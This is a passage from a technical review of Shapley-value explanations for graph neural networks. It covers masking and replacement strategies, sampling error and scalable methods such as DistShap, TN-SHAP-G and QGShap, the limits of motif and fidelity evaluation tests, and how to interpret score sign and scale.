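The other remedy is to make the altered graphs more realistic without changing the network. *Generating In-Distribution Proxy Graphs for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* describes MixupExplainer as combining the explanation with an irrelevant part of another graph. The paper's own method trains a model to generate a realistic graph that preserves the information in the explanation. *D4Explainer* (2023) uses a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic graphs and can add edges as well as remove them. These methods were not designed for Shapley values, which would require a new set of realistic graphs for every coalition.

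Janisiów and colleagues replace the masked part of a molecule with other fragments and average the predictions. They tried two ways of getting the fragments. CReM takes them from a database of known compounds, using only those that occur next to the same kind of atoms. DiffLinker generates new ones with a diffusion model, which sometimes produces molecules that are invalid or impossible to make.

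In the test on pairs of molecules, the average difference in predictions for fragments with one attachment point was 1.68 with CReM and 2.08 with zeroed features. For fragments with several attachment points, it was 1.32 with CReM and 1.60 with zeroed features. The network's internal representations of the altered molecules were also closer to those of the original data with CReM. However, CReM produced valid molecules for only 88% of the pairs with one attachment point and 53% of those with several, so the averages cover different sets of molecules. The differences are still large, possibly because the new fragments attach at the same points as the old ones, and those points can differ between the two molecules.

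CReM would be hard to use with single atoms as players, because it replaces a whole ring if any atom in the ring is masked, so it can't represent a coalition that includes only five of a ring's six atoms. It works better with chemical fragments as players, provided each ring belongs to a single fragment. For a molecule with ten fragments, averaging over 20 replacements per coalition would take about 20,000 runs of the network.

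Realistic replacements can also put back what the user wanted to remove. Suppose 90% of the fragments next to a certain ring in the database contain a nitro group, and the network outputs 1 with the group and 0 without it. If a method samples replacements in those proportions, the average output after masking the group is 0.9, so the group appears to matter very little even though the prediction depends on it entirely.

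## The cost of computing the scores, and the error from sampling

Under any removal rule, the Shapley formula uses the network's output for every coalition. With more than about 20 players, there are usually too many coalitions to run, so larger graphs need an approximation. If one edge then scores 0.05 and another 0.04, the difference may come from the network or only from approximation error.

### How the number of players grows

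The number of directed edges that can affect a prediction about one node rises steeply with the depth of the network. If every node has d neighbours, d directed edges lead into the target node and d² lead into its neighbours, so the Shapley calculation for a two-layer network has d + d² players. A third layer adds as many as d³ more. With ten neighbours per node, there are 110 players for two layers and up to 1,110 for three.

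Real neighbourhoods can be much larger than an estimate based on the average number of neighbours. Papers in Cora have about four neighbours each, which would give 20 players, but the papers that Akkas and Azad explained had 159 players on average. This is probably because a few heavily cited papers are neighbours of many others and add all their own citations to those neighbourhoods. The number of players also varies widely within one graph, ranging from 6 to 7,043 for the 100 Facebook pages in the same study.

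*Scalable GNN Explanations with Distributed Shapley Values* (Akkas, Devarakonda and Azad, 2026) reports the largest two-layer neighbourhoods in some bigger graphs. They had 470,080 edges in a citation graph, 2.7 million in a graph of products bought together, and 37.8 million in a graph of Reddit posts, which is a third of all the edges in that graph.

### Too few samples, a poor fit and missing players

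An approximate score can be wrong because the method drew too few coalitions, because it fitted a model that doesn't match the network, or because it left out some of the players. Drawing more coalitions reliably reduces only the first of these, the sampling error.

*Adalina* (2026) gives an upper limit on the number of runs that one version of KernelSHAP needs. For a molecule of 30 atoms and a network whose output lies between -1 and 1, the limit is about 300,000 runs to keep the combined error of the 30 scores (the square root of the sum of their squared errors) below 0.1 with 95% probability. Because the limit covers the worst case, far fewer runs may be enough. For a fixed combined error, the limit grows slightly faster than the number of players n, in proportion to n log n.

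*First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) gives conditions under which the usual large-sample error formula becomes reliable. For KernelSHAP with n players, it is enough for the number of samples to grow in proportion to n (log n)⁴. For LeverageSHAP, a variant that draws every coalition size equally often, n (log n)² is enough. Under both conditions, the number of samples per player grows with n.

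Small scores need more samples than large ones to reach the same percentage error. *TN-SHAP-G* shows that the number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the score. Suppose an edge's marginal contributions have a standard deviation of 0.2. Estimating a score of 0.1 to within about 10% takes about 400 sampled contributions, while a score of 0.01 takes about 40,000. The order of low-scoring edges in a ranking can therefore be mostly noise even when the top of the ranking is stable.

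A poor fit makes sampling error worse in KernelSHAP. The linear model's misfit does no harm when the regression includes every coalition, but with a sample, the scores depend on which coalitions it contains. In the a-b-c game with absent nodes deleted, two complementary pairs of coalitions are enough to determine all three scores:

| Coalitions in the sample | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and bc, c and ab | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
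| a and bc, b and ac | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| all six | 0.433 | 0.133 | 0.433 |

If the game had no interactions, either sample would give the exact scores. Mayer and Wüthrich show that this holds for any number of players once the sample contains enough independent coalitions. *PolySHAP* (2026) improves the fit by adding interaction terms to the regression. But for 30 players, including every pair raises the number of coefficients from 30 to 465. The method's guarantee requires more samples as coefficients are added.

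Some methods fit a more flexible model and compute the scores from that model alone, so any remaining misfit causes errors in the scores. If the model can't represent the game, taking more samples will not remove these errors.

Leaving out players is harmless if they can't affect the output, as with the edges that GNNShap prunes. *FSX* (2026) goes further by selecting a small set of key nodes and dividing the output only among them. It also gives more weight to some orders of joining, so its scores are not ordinary Shapley values. In the earlier example, where the output is 1 if at least two of four neighbours are present, each neighbour has a Shapley value of 0.25. If only two of them are players and the others are always absent, those two score 0.5 each. If the others are always present, the two players score 0, because the output is already 1 before either joins. Both results are exact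 for the smaller game, so drawing more samples would not reveal that they differ from the original 0.25.

### DistShap: dividing the work among GPUs

Akkas and colleagues' DistShap uses the same edge game and sampling scheme as GNNShap but spreads the computation over many GPUs. Each GPU receives a copy of the target's neighbourhood. Even the largest Reddit neighbourhood, including its features, needs only about 1 GB of memory.

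Each GPU then draws its own share of the coalitions. Coalitions with more edges take longer to run, so a careless division would leave some GPUs idle while others finish. DistShap avoids this by giving both members of each complementary pair to the same GPU. Every pair contains each edge exactly once, so GPUs with the same number of pairs do the same amount of work. The GPUs run the network on their coalitions in batches, without exchanging any data.

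The regression is harder to divide among the GPUs. With 100,000 edges and 600,000 coalitions, the matrix that records which edges each coalition contains has 60 billion entries. Solving the equations directly would also require the GPUs to combine a 100,000 by 100,000 matrix. DistShap instead uses conjugate gradients, a method that improves a set of trial scores step by step. Each GPU keeps only the rows for its own coalitions, and at each step the GPUs exchange little more than one number per edge. This communication took about 2% of the solver's time.

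Akkas and colleagues tested DistShap on 50 nodes from each of six graphs, using two-layer networks. On the three largest graphs, they chose nodes with 50,000 to 100,000 edges in their neighbourhoods and drew 600,000 coalitions for each. GNNShap and GraphSVX ran out of memory on these graphs, and GNNExplainer had the next best Fidelity+ when the test removed 30 edges:

| Graph | Fidelity+, DistShap | Fidelity+, GNNExplainer | Seconds, DistShap on 128 GPUs | Seconds, GNNExplainer on one GPU |
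|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 0.291 | 0.095 | 129 | 61 |
| Products | 0.086 | 0.042 | 106 | 79 |
| Reddit | 0.202 | 0.085 | 171 | 1,092 |

Across all 128 GPUs, DistShap used about 270 times as much GPU time as GNNExplainer on the citation graph and 20 times as much on Reddit. But it scaled well, running 11.1 to 13.5 times faster with 16 times as many GPUs (128 instead of 8). DistShap and GNNShap had nearly the same fidelity on the smaller graphs, where GNNShap could also run.

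According to its abstract, DistShap is the first method to scale to GNN models with millions of edges. The graphs were that large, but the largest games had at most 100,000 players. For the 37.8-million-edge neighbourhood, 600,000 samples would leave most scores undetermined.

With 50,000 to 100,000 players, there are only 6 to 12 samples per edge, compared with at least 18 on one of the smaller graphs, even though the theory allows for more samples per player in larger games. The two coalitions in a pair together make up the full set of edges, so apart from fixing the total, each pair supplies only one independent equation. This leaves three to six equations per unknown score.

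Akkas and colleagues chose the number of samples by increasing it until Fidelity+ stopped improving. As with GNNShap, this gives evidence about the highest-ranked edges but not the other scores. Exact values are not feasible to compute at this size, but running DistShap twice with different random coalitions and comparing the scores would directly estimate the sampling error.

### TN-SHAP-G: fitting a tensor network

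Heidari and Rabusseau's TN-SHAP-G also fits a model to sampled coalitions, but its model can represent interactions. The model is a tensor network, which stores one very large table as many small, linked tables. Here, the large table would hold the GNN's output for every coalition. Each node of the graph gets a small table with one half for "present" and one for "absent". Nodes joined by an edge share an index with χ possible values, where χ is called the bond dimension.

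To look up a coalition, one selects the right half of each small table, multiplies together one entry from each and adds up the products over all settings of the shared indices. For a-b-c with absent nodes deleted, χ = 1 is enough, so there is nothing to add up:

| Node | Absent | Present |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 1 |
| b | 0.6 | 1 |
| c | 0 | 1 |

The product is 1 × 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 if only a and c are present, 1 if all three are present, and 0 for every other coalition. These six numbers reproduce all eight coalition values.

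The Shapley values follow from a formula that Guillermo Owen published in 1972. If every other node is present independently with probability t, adding a raises the output by t × (0.6 + 0.4t) on average, because c must be present and b adds 0.4 if it is also present. Averaging 0.6t + 0.4t² over all t from 0 to 1 gives a's Shapley value, 0.3 + 0.133 = 0.433. b's Shapley value is the average of 0.4t², which is 0.133. The joint effect of a and c is 0.6 + 0.4t, which averages to 0.8, the same as their Grabisch-Roubens pair score.

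For a larger graph, the method has three steps:

1. Draw coalitions of all sizes, with extra connected groups, single nodes and pairs, and run the GNN on each.
2. Adjust the entries of the small tables until the tensor network reproduces those outputs as closely as possible, and test it on coalitions kept out of the fitting.
3. Compute each node's average effect at a limited number of values of t, find the polynomial through those points and integrate it. This needs no further runs of the GNN.

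### When a small tensor network is enough

The tables are small only if χ is small, and the size of χ depends on how the two sides of any cut through the graph affect each other. Suppose we cut the graph into parts A and B and arrange the coalition values in a matrix, with a row for each coalition within A and a column for each coalition within B. The rank of this matrix is the number of linearly independent rows. It is 1 if the effects of A and B simply multiply, as in the a-b-c game, and at most 2 if they add. Heidari and Rabusseau prove that a tensor network can match the game exactly only if this rank is at most χ^k for every cut, where k is the number of edges cut. Meeting this condition doesn't guarantee that a small network will work.

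The condition suits GNNs in which most effects are local, but a nonlinear readout can violate it. For example, a network might take a chain of 20 atoms and output 1 if at least ten are present and 0 otherwise. Cutting the chain in the middle gives a matrix of rank 11, because each possible number of atoms on the left, from 0 to 10, produces a different pattern of outputs. The bond at the cut would need χ of at least 11, while most of the paper's tests used 8 or less.

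The shape of the tensor network also affects the accuracy of the scores. When Heidari and Rabusseau arranged the small tables in a chain instead of following the molecule's bonds, the correlation between the pair scores and the exact ones was 0.05 to 0.15 lower.

They also prove that the number of GNN runs needed grows almost in proportion to the number of nodes, if χ and the number of neighbours per node stay fixed. In their smaller tests, they fitted several thousand entries to only ten coalitions per atom, so the proof gives little support for the accuracy there, which they found by experiment.

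### Agreement with exact values

Heidari and Rabusseau compared the scores with exact values on graphs of up to 20 nodes. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of scores are proportional. Unless the table says otherwise, absent nodes have average features:

| Test | Single nodes | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Mutagenicity molecules | 0.993 | 0.969 |
| Synthetic graphs of 11 nodes, 115 GNN runs | 0.994 | |
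| Mutagenicity, baseline of all ones | 0.998 | 0.719 |
| Myerson values, three benzene-dataset molecules | 0.965 | 0.969 |
| Graph transformer, six molecules, absent atoms' input representations set to zero | 0.915 | |

According to the abstract and introduction, this accuracy takes very few runs, and the introduction reports a similarity above 0.99 from as few as 50. However, in the paper's comparison of run counts, 50 is the number needed to exceed 0.95, compared with 500 for permutation sampling and 5,000 for SHAP-IQ, a sampling method that also estimates interactions. The difference matters because even poor estimates can exceed 0.95. The two poor estimates for a-b-c in the earlier table have similarities of 0.98 and 0.97 with the exact scores, although one gives b a score of zero and the other gives c a much lower score than a.

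TN-SHAP-G does worst on groups of nodes and on models with long-range effects. For triples of atoms, the similarity was only 0.48 with the basic sampling scheme, but it rose to 0.91 after Heidari and Rabusseau added coalitions that differ in all three atoms of a triangle. The graph transformer lets every atom influence every other directly, so its game is harder to represent with links only along bonds. Tuning raised its similarity from 0.801 to 0.915. Pair scores were also less accurate when absent atoms were deleted.

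The test on unused coalitions in step 2 can miss such problems because it measures the average fit, while the error bounds for the scores depend on the largest error. If the tensor network is within ε of the GNN on every coalition, each Shapley value is within 2ε of the exact one, and each pair score within 4ε. With the all-ones baseline, the tensor network explained 99% of the variation in the GNN's outputs, but its pair scores had a similarity of only 0.72. For the transformer, it explained just 52%, yet the single-node scores were fairly close.

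TN-SHAP-G has no speed advantage on small molecules. In the faster of two set-ups, fitting it took 4.1 seconds on average, while GraphSHAP-IQ produced exact scores in 2.1 seconds. The paper reports that TN-SHAP-G becomes faster after about five queries on the same molecule, but this comparison counts GraphSHAP-IQ's full computation time for every query, even though GraphSHAP-IQ could reuse its Möbius interactions.

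TN-SHAP-G is more useful where GraphSHAP-IQ runs out of memory, as it did on several large protein graphs. For graphs with more than about 100 nodes, TN-SHAP-G merges the nodes into 12 to 18 regions, fits a tensor network to the regions and divides their scores among the nodes. On ten protein graphs with up to 620 nodes, this method explained more than 80% of the variation in the GNN's outputs. The scores added up to almost exactly the right total, but they could do so even if they were divided incorrectly among the nodes. Exact values are not available for these graphs, so the accuracy of the individual node scores is unknown.

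### QGShap: a simulated quantum computation

Jena, Shivottam and Mishra (2025), in *QGShap*, propose computing the scores on a quantum computer. To reach an error of ε, ordinary sampling needs a number of runs proportional to 1/ε², while amplitude estimation, a quantum routine, needs a number proportional to 1/ε. For an error of 0.01, that is roughly 10,000 runs versus 100, ignoring constant factors.

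QGShap's experiments do not achieve this speed-up. They first use an ordinary computer to run the GNN on every non-empty coalition, then load the outputs into a simulated quantum circuit. Once those outputs are available, the Shapley formula could give the exact scores almost immediately. The method could save time only if the GNN itself ran as a quantum circuit on many coalitions in superposition.

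Jena and colleagues limited the test graphs for their quantum method, QGShap, to 8 nodes, so each graph had 255 non-empty coalitions. The simulations for their two datasets still took about 31 and 42 hours. QGShap ranked the two correct nodes highest in every test graph. This result supports using Shapley values on tiny graphs, but it isn't evidence for the quantum method.

### Choosing a method

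| Method | Access to the model | Guarantee | Practical size | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All coalitions | outputs only | exact | about 20 players | any order |
| GNNShap | outputs only | none for its sampler | thousands of edges per prediction | no |
| DistShap | outputs only | none for its sampler | 100,000 edges per prediction, with 128 GPUs | no |
| GraphSHAP-IQ | outputs, number of layers, linear readout | exact | receptive fields of about 16 nodes | any order |
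| TN-SHAP-G | outputs only | error at most twice the worst misfit, which is usually unknown | 20 nodes checked against exact values, 620 with merged nodes | pairs, and triples with extra sampling |
| QGShap | outputs now, a quantum version of the GNN for any speed-up | within a chosen error | 8 nodes, simulated | no |

For a molecule and a GNN with a linear readout, GraphSHAP-IQ is the best choice if the receptive fields are small. If the readout is nonlinear, TN-SHAP-G is worth trying, and a user can first compare its scores with exact values on the smallest molecules in the same dataset. For predictions on large citation or social networks, sampling is the only option, and it is safer to report the few highest-ranked edges than to interpret the sizes of thousands of small scores.

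## Testing whether the scores show what the model used

On a small graph, it is feasible to compute the exact Shapley values and compare an estimate with them. This comparison tests only the accuracy of the estimate. If the players or the removal rule are poorly suited to the network, the exact values are uninformative, but an estimate that matches them still passes.

In an extreme case, where all nodes in a planted-motif graph have the same features, the average-feature baseline gives every node an exact score of zero. A program that always returned zeros would match these scores perfectly but find the motif no better than guessing. Extra samples can also make a method worse at finding the motif, as happened with GraphSVX on planted cycles.

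Motif tests compare the highest-ranked parts of a graph with a ground-truth motif. They don't run the network, so they are informative only if the network relies on that motif. Fidelity tests run the network on altered graphs, removing the highest-ranked parts or keeping only those parts, and measure how the output changes. The result depends on how the tester alters the graphs.

### When the network relies on something else

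*BAGEL* (2022) notes that it is not always clear whether a model used the ground truth to make its decision. For example, a network could tell a planted house from a five-node cycle by detecting only the house's triangle, which the cycle lacks. In a 25-node graph, the exact Shapley values would then be one third for each node of the triangle and zero for every other node. A test that selects the five highest-scoring nodes would find about three of the house's five, so the explanation would be marked down even though it correctly shows what the network used.

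In *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations*, Himmelhuber, Joblin and colleagues (2021) found evidence that a network can classify a node correctly from only part of the planted pattern around it. They trained a three-layer graph convolutional network on BA-Shapes, the graph with 80 planted houses, and measured the entropy of its predictions, a measure of uncertainty, when it ran on only part of a node's neighbourhood. For nodes at the shoulder of a house, the average entropy was 0.96 with the whole house and 0.93 with the whole receptive field. The square or the triangle inside the house also led to the correct class, with similarly low entropy.

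Himmelhuber and colleagues suggest searching for the smallest motif that leads to the right prediction and using it as the ground truth. This would suit the network better, but the search has to run the network on isolated motifs, so the motif test would also have the problems of fidelity tests.

A graph may also contain several motifs when one would be enough. If a molecule has two nitro groups and both count as ground truth, a method that returns one connected subgraph can find at most half of the ground truth.

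Many papers report the AUC, the chance that a random motif edge ranks above a random other edge, which can make the results look better than they are. Suppose a neighbourhood has 500 edges, six of them in the motif, and ten irrelevant edges rank above all six. The AUC is 484/494, or 0.98, although none of the top ten edges belongs to the motif. Himmelhuber and colleagues measured an average AUC of 0.98 for GNNExplainer on the shoulder nodes, but the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends on how many of the selected edges are correct, was only 0.51.

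They also object to giving the explainer the motif's size, as the tests of GraphSVX and MAGE did. Someone explaining a real prediction would not know how many edges to include. For the node at the top of a house, GNNExplainer's six highest-ranked edges included 65% of the motif on average, and its top 20 included 98%.

### Scores do best under their own removal rule

Fidelity tests avoid the need for a known motif, but they require a removal rule. In the one-layer a-b-c network with a readout, the exact Shapley values rank a and c first if absent nodes are deleted. They rank b first if absent nodes are isolated and keep their features. To compare the two rankings, we can remove the top node and record how far the output falls from 1:

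| Top node | Fall when deleted | Fall when isolated |
|---|---|---|
| a (scores based on deletion) | 1 | 0.4 |
| b (scores based on isolation) | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Each ranking does better when tested under the rule that produced it, so this test can't show which ranking better reflects what the model used. Comparing the scores with exact values can't show this either, because both sets of scores are exact.

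Di Mauro and colleagues found the same pattern in trained networks. They used Integrated Gradients, a continuous analogue of the Shapley value that adds up gradients as the edges go gradually from off to on. For each graph, they ranked the edges once based on deleting them and once based on silencing their messages. They then removed up to half of the edges by each method, starting with the highest-ranked, and measured how far the output fell.

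The comparison covered 11 combinations of dataset and network, with 40 trained networks for each. In nine combinations, each ranking did better under its own rule. The control used networks that simply add up messages, where deletion and silencing should be equivalent, and the results differed by less than 0.00001. For GNNExplainer, each version did better under its own rule in only four of the 11 combinations.

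The study doesn't include Shapley scores, but a Shapley method computes every coalition's value under one removal rule, so it should have a similar advantage when tested under that rule. GNNShap and SubgraphX both did well in fidelity tests that used their own removal rules. Repeating those tests under other rules would show how much of their lead remains.

The result also depends on what replaces the removed parts. *Zorro* (2021) tests whether the prediction stays the same when the features outside the explanation vary at random. It reports that an explanation can preserve the predicted class on its own and still do badly in this test.

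Fidelity+ can also be low for a correct explanation, even if the network handles altered graphs well. If either of two nitro groups is enough for a prediction, each has a Shapley value of 0.5. Removing only one of them doesn't change the prediction, so an explanation that selects only that group gets a Fidelity+ of zero.

Some evidence supports removal tests. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) compares explainers' combined scores for necessity and sufficiency with how well they recover known motifs. The two were strongly correlated on BA-Shapes, Tree-Cycles and a mutagenicity dataset. Agreement is much weaker for other networks and measures, so a user can't assume the result carries over to a new model.

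### Completing the graph before testing it

Several researchers have tried to correct fidelity tests by making the altered graphs more realistic. *Deconfounding to Explanation Evaluation in Graph Neural Networks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of how unrealistic graphs can distort these tests. A network correctly classified a graph as containing a house, but gave that class a probability of only 0.21 when run on the house alone. The probability was 0.70 for another subgraph that contained less of the relevant information.

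One correction trains a generative model on the dataset. Given an explanation, the model generates extra edges to make it resemble a whole graph from the same data. The test runs the graph neural network on many of the resulting graphs and averages the outputs, with weights intended to remove the effect of the unfamiliar input.

Wu and colleagues ranked six explainers with and without this correction. For the planted motifs and handwritten digits, they compared the rankings with one based on how much of each explanation belonged to the known motif or digit. For film reviews, 70 volunteers chose the best explanations. The table gives the rank correlation with these reference rankings, where 1 is perfect agreement:

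| Dataset | Explanation alone | Completed graph |
|---|---|---|
| Trees with planted motifs | 0.011 | 0.943 |
| Handwritten digits | -0.142 | 0.943 |
| Film reviews | 0.657 | 0.714 |

With six explainers, a correlation of 0.943 means that the two orders differ only by a swap of two adjacent explainers. But on the digits, the six corrected scores lay between 10.8% and 12.3%, so small errors could change the order. Agreement on individual explanations remained weak. GNNExplainer's correlation on the digits rose from -0.11 to 0.17.

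The generated graphs also only partly fixed the problem. On the trees, the network's average output was 0.958 for the full graph, 0.438 for the true motif alone and 0.603 for the completed motif. One reason may be that the generator can add edges but not nodes.

None of the six explainers uses Shapley values. One could apply the correction to a finished Shapley explanation, but the test would then use completed graphs, while the scores came from incomplete ones. A low result could come from a poor explanation or from the difference between the two removal rules.

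### Removing only a few edges

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, instead keep the altered graphs close to the original. Their version of Fidelity+ removes each edge of the explanation with a probability of 0.1, and their Fidelity- keeps the whole explanation and removes each of the other edges with the same probability. They average the change in output over 50 random samples.

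To test the measures, they took the known motifs and made increasingly bad versions by dropping correct edges and adding wrong ones. Fidelity+ should fall as the errors increase, giving a correlation of -1 with the number of errors, and Fidelity- should rise, giving 1. These are the results for a graph convolutional network:

| Dataset | Fidelity+ | Corrected Fidelity+ | Fidelity- | Corrected Fidelity- |
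|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-Cycles | 0.229 | -0.990 | -0.210 | 0.990 |
| Tree-Grid | 0.095 | -1.000 | 0.457 | 1.000 |
| BA-2motifs | -0.924 | -1.000 | 0.819 | 1.000 |
| MUTAG | -0.190 | -1.000 | -0.276 | 1.000 |

The usual measures worked fairly well on BA-2motifs and badly on the other three datasets, while the corrected ones worked on all four. The correction also worked for a graph isomorphism network on three of the datasets, but on Tree-Grid it ranked the explanations in exactly the wrong order, with a correlation of 1 for Fidelity+.

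Zheng, Shirani and colleagues suggest that this network generalises poorly on Tree-Grid. It is also possible that the network relies on something other than the grids. In that case, the fidelity measure could correctly reflect what the network used even though the planted motif does not, and comparing the scores with the motif could not reveal this.

The corrected Fidelity+ also measures something different from a Shapley value. For an explanation with six edges, it removes exactly one edge in 35% of the samples and more than one in only 11%. Most of the result therefore comes from removing single edges from an otherwise intact graph, which is occlusion. If either of two edges is enough for an output of 1, an explanation containing both gets an ordinary Fidelity+ of 1, because removing both lowers the output to 0. Its corrected score is only 0.01, the chance of removing both at once, so the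 test would barely distinguish it from two irrelevant edges.

Neither version penalises large explanations, and selecting the whole graph gives a perfect result, so comparisons are fair only between explanations of the same size.

### Training new networks on the explanations

*Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Zhang, Betala and Agarwal, 2026) tests whether an explanation helps a new network generalise. Its Explanation-Generalization Score assumes that the true causes of a label should predict it even when other properties of the graphs change.

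In one test, researchers find the substructure that an explainer selects most often and mark every occurrence of it in the dataset. They then train a new network with a penalty for depending on nodes outside those occurrences, and test it on graphs that differ from the training data, such as heavier molecules. The score is the percentage by which the new network's accuracy exceeds that of a network trained without explanations.

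The study included 11,200 networks of four GNN types, trained on two synthetic and two molecular datasets. In the main results for graph attention networks, the known motifs improved accuracy by 0.01% to 10.58%. These figures are somewhat optimistic because each is the best result among several test sets. With graph isomorphism networks, even the known motifs reduced accuracy in two of the tests on one molecular dataset.

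The scores for actual explainers were harder to interpret. On graphs with planted triangles, many explainers scored exactly zero. The most common substructure in their explanations was often a path of three nodes, which occurs nearly everywhere. The procedure then marked every node as important, so the penalty had no effect. A zero therefore reflects both the explanations and how the test summarises them.

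The score also measures what causes the label in the data, which the original network may not have learned. Suppose every toxic molecule in the training data happens to contain bromine, and a network predicts toxicity from bromine alone. The bromine atom is the correct explanation of that network's predictions, but it would get a low score because a new network trained to rely on bromine would do badly on molecules where bromine and toxicity don't occur together. That result might be useful for finding new chemistry, but not for checking the original network for faults.

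### Comparisons with gradients and learned masks

Independent evidence on Shapley methods is limited, and much of it concerns SubgraphX. In the GraphXAI benchmark, SubgraphX recovered motifs well but preserved the prediction worse than random edges did.

GraphFramEx, another benchmark, uses real graphs and combines the two fidelity measures into one score, which Zhang, Betala and Agarwal describe as a weighted harmonic mean of Fidelity+ and 1 minus Fidelity-. For the explanation of a-b-c that selects a and c, those values are 1 and 0.6 under deletion, so with equal weights the score is 0.75. A harmonic mean is low if either part is low, so an explanation has to do well on both to score highly. Any distortion in the altered graphs still affects the score.

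Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (*Measuring What Matters*, 2026) compared eight explainers on ten tasks, generating about two million explanations. They deleted edges in the order each explainer gave and counted how often this left the output lower than deleting the same number at random did. In node classification, Integrated Gradients won 87% of these comparisons, and a simpler method that multiplies each input by its gradient won 86%. GNNExplainer won 54%, and GraphMask, which learns which messages to silence, won 43%. A random order would win about half, or somewhat less because ties count as losses.

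Nerini and colleagues note that the strong results for gradient methods agree with those of GraphXAI and GraphFramEx. But none of the eight explainers they tested is a Shapley method. They excluded SubgraphX because they required each method to have an open-source licence, score both edges and features, and work on every task. The study gives good reason to compare a Shapley method with gradients as well as with GNNExplainer, but it doesn't show which would perform best.

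*GInX-Eval* compares SubgraphX with gradient and mask methods and with three controls: a ranking of edges by the known motif, the reverse of that ranking, and a random ranking. If a test doesn't score the motif ranking above its reverse, either the test doesn't work or the network doesn't use the motif, and the test's ranking of real explainers means little until we know which.

### Deleting edges by their Shapley scores

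Akkas and Azad ran a more practical test in their sparsification study. They deleted the edges with the lowest average scores, which Fidelity+ does not test, and measured the network's accuracy on the true labels.

GNNShap's scores also did well on graphs other than Cora. With graph attention networks, 80% of the edges could be removed from PubMed, and 55% from a co-author graph, without loss of accuracy. The alternatives tested were GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and three gradient methods. They did not differ significantly from one another overall, though PGExplainer tended to do worst.

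Akkas and Azad also compared GNNShap with three methods designed to thin out graphs by learning during training which edges to drop. Deleting edges according to GNNShap's scores preserved more accuracy. On Cora, deleting 80% of the edges reduced the arithmetic for message passing in a convolutional network by 64%, from 305,000 operations to 110,000.

These results show that the average scores are useful for deciding which edges to delete. They are weaker evidence about any single explanation, because averaging over many nodes cancels out much of the error in the individual scores. The test also comes from GNNShap's developers and deletes edges, as GNNShap does. An independent comparison that blocked messages instead of deleting edges would show whether the advantage depends on the removal rule.

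### Stability under repetition and small changes

An explanation is hard to trust if running the method twice gives different answers. Nerini and colleagues repeated each explanation and found that gradient methods always gave the same result, while GNNExplainer had an average stability of 0.96 out of 1 for edges in node classification. But Di Mauro and colleagues found that repeated runs of GNNExplainer often produced weakly correlated rankings.

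Different datasets may explain part of this, and so may the way stability is measured. Nerini and colleagues scale each list of scores to a vector of length 1, then subtract half the distance between the two vectors from 1. Suppose one run scores two edges 0.5 and 0.6, and the next scores them 0.6 and 0.5. The ranking has reversed, but the stability is still 0.91. For Shapley methods that sample coalitions, comparing the rankings from separate runs as well as the scores is therefore useful.

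Small changes to the graph can affect explanations even more. In *Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2024) looked for changes that would disrupt an explanation while leaving the prediction correct and the originally selected edges in place. Changing only two edges could replace 70% of the edges in the explanation. They chose the changes deliberately, so this result is closer to a worst case than to the effect of ordinary data errors. They mainly targeted explanation methods that learn masks.

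Exact Shapley values are partly protected against this. By the same argument as for TN-SHAP-G's error bound, they change little if the network's output changes little on every coalition. But an unchanged prediction only means that the output is the same on the full coalition, and the outputs on all the others may have changed a great deal.

A large change in the scores can also be correct. Suppose a network classifies an account as fraudulent if it has a link to at least one known fraudster. A single such link has a Shapley value of 1. Adding a second leaves the prediction unchanged, but each link now scores 0.5 because either is enough. A stability test would count this change against the explanation, although the scores describe the network correctly both times. A tester can distinguish this case from a real fault by comparing the network's outputs on the same coalitions before and after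 adding the link.

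## What a Shapley score on a graph can be taken to mean

If the scores are exact and the network gives sensible outputs on every altered graph, a score of 0.3 for an atom means that the output rises by 0.3 on average when the atom joins a coalition. People often draw conclusions from such scores that don't follow from this definition.

### Sign, size and scale

The meaning of a positive score depends on the output being explained. *Cross-Species Multitask Learning with Molecular and ADME Descriptors* (Seomun and Yoo, 2026) explains predictions of whether liver enzymes break down a drug candidate quickly. In that paper, a positive score counts towards "unstable" for a property of the whole molecule, but towards "stable" for a bond.

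*Homogeneous catalyst graph neural network* (Aguilar-Bejarano, Özcan and colleagues, 2025) predicts which of two mirror-image products a catalyst favours, with a positive output for one product and a negative output for the other. An atom with a positive score therefore makes the catalyst more selective if the prediction is positive and less selective if it is negative.

The size of a score is harder to interpret. In *Feature Importance* (2023), Verdinelli and Wasserman ask what a Shapley value of 7.2 means. For a single prediction, the value is in the units of the model's output, so 7.2 means an average change of 7.2 in that output. But no single alteration of the graph need change the output by that amount.

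For a classifier, the scale also matters. A network usually computes a raw score, the log-odds (or logit), and then converts it into a probability. Log-odds of 0 correspond to a probability of 0.5, and each further step up adds less probability than the one before. The two scales can give the same atom scores of opposite sign:

| Atoms present | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0.500 |
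| a | 1 | 0.731 |
| b | 6 | 0.998 |
| a, b | 4 | 0.982 |
| **Score of a** | -0.5 | 0.108 |
| **Score of b** | 4.5 | 0.374 |

Atom a raises the log-odds by 1 when it joins first and lowers them by 2 when it joins second, so its score is negative. On the probability scale, its score is positive because the network is already almost certain when the atom joins second, which makes that change tiny. Both scores are correct. Roth's fragment scores use log-odds and the EdgeSHAPer protocol uses probabilities, so the sizes of their scores are not comparable, and even the signs can differ.

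### The model, the molecule and the network's inner workings

A score describes how a model's output responds to changes in the graph, and this response may not match the chemistry. *Explainable artificial intelligence reveals divergent learning* compares three graph attention networks. One uses the ordinary molecular graph, another uses a reduced graph whose nodes are groups of atoms, and the third starts with atoms and merges them into groups partway through. On 13 datasets, their accuracy did not differ significantly.

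The networks' EdgeSHAPer scores did differ. For one compound that blocks the enzyme carbonic anhydrase, the phosphate groups counted strongly against activity in the first two networks, which wrongly predicted that the compound was inactive. In the third, which correctly predicted that it was active, a phosphate group counted strongly in favour. Chemists already knew that these groups bind a zinc ion that the enzyme needs, so the researchers could check the scores against existing knowledge, but they did not run a new experiment.

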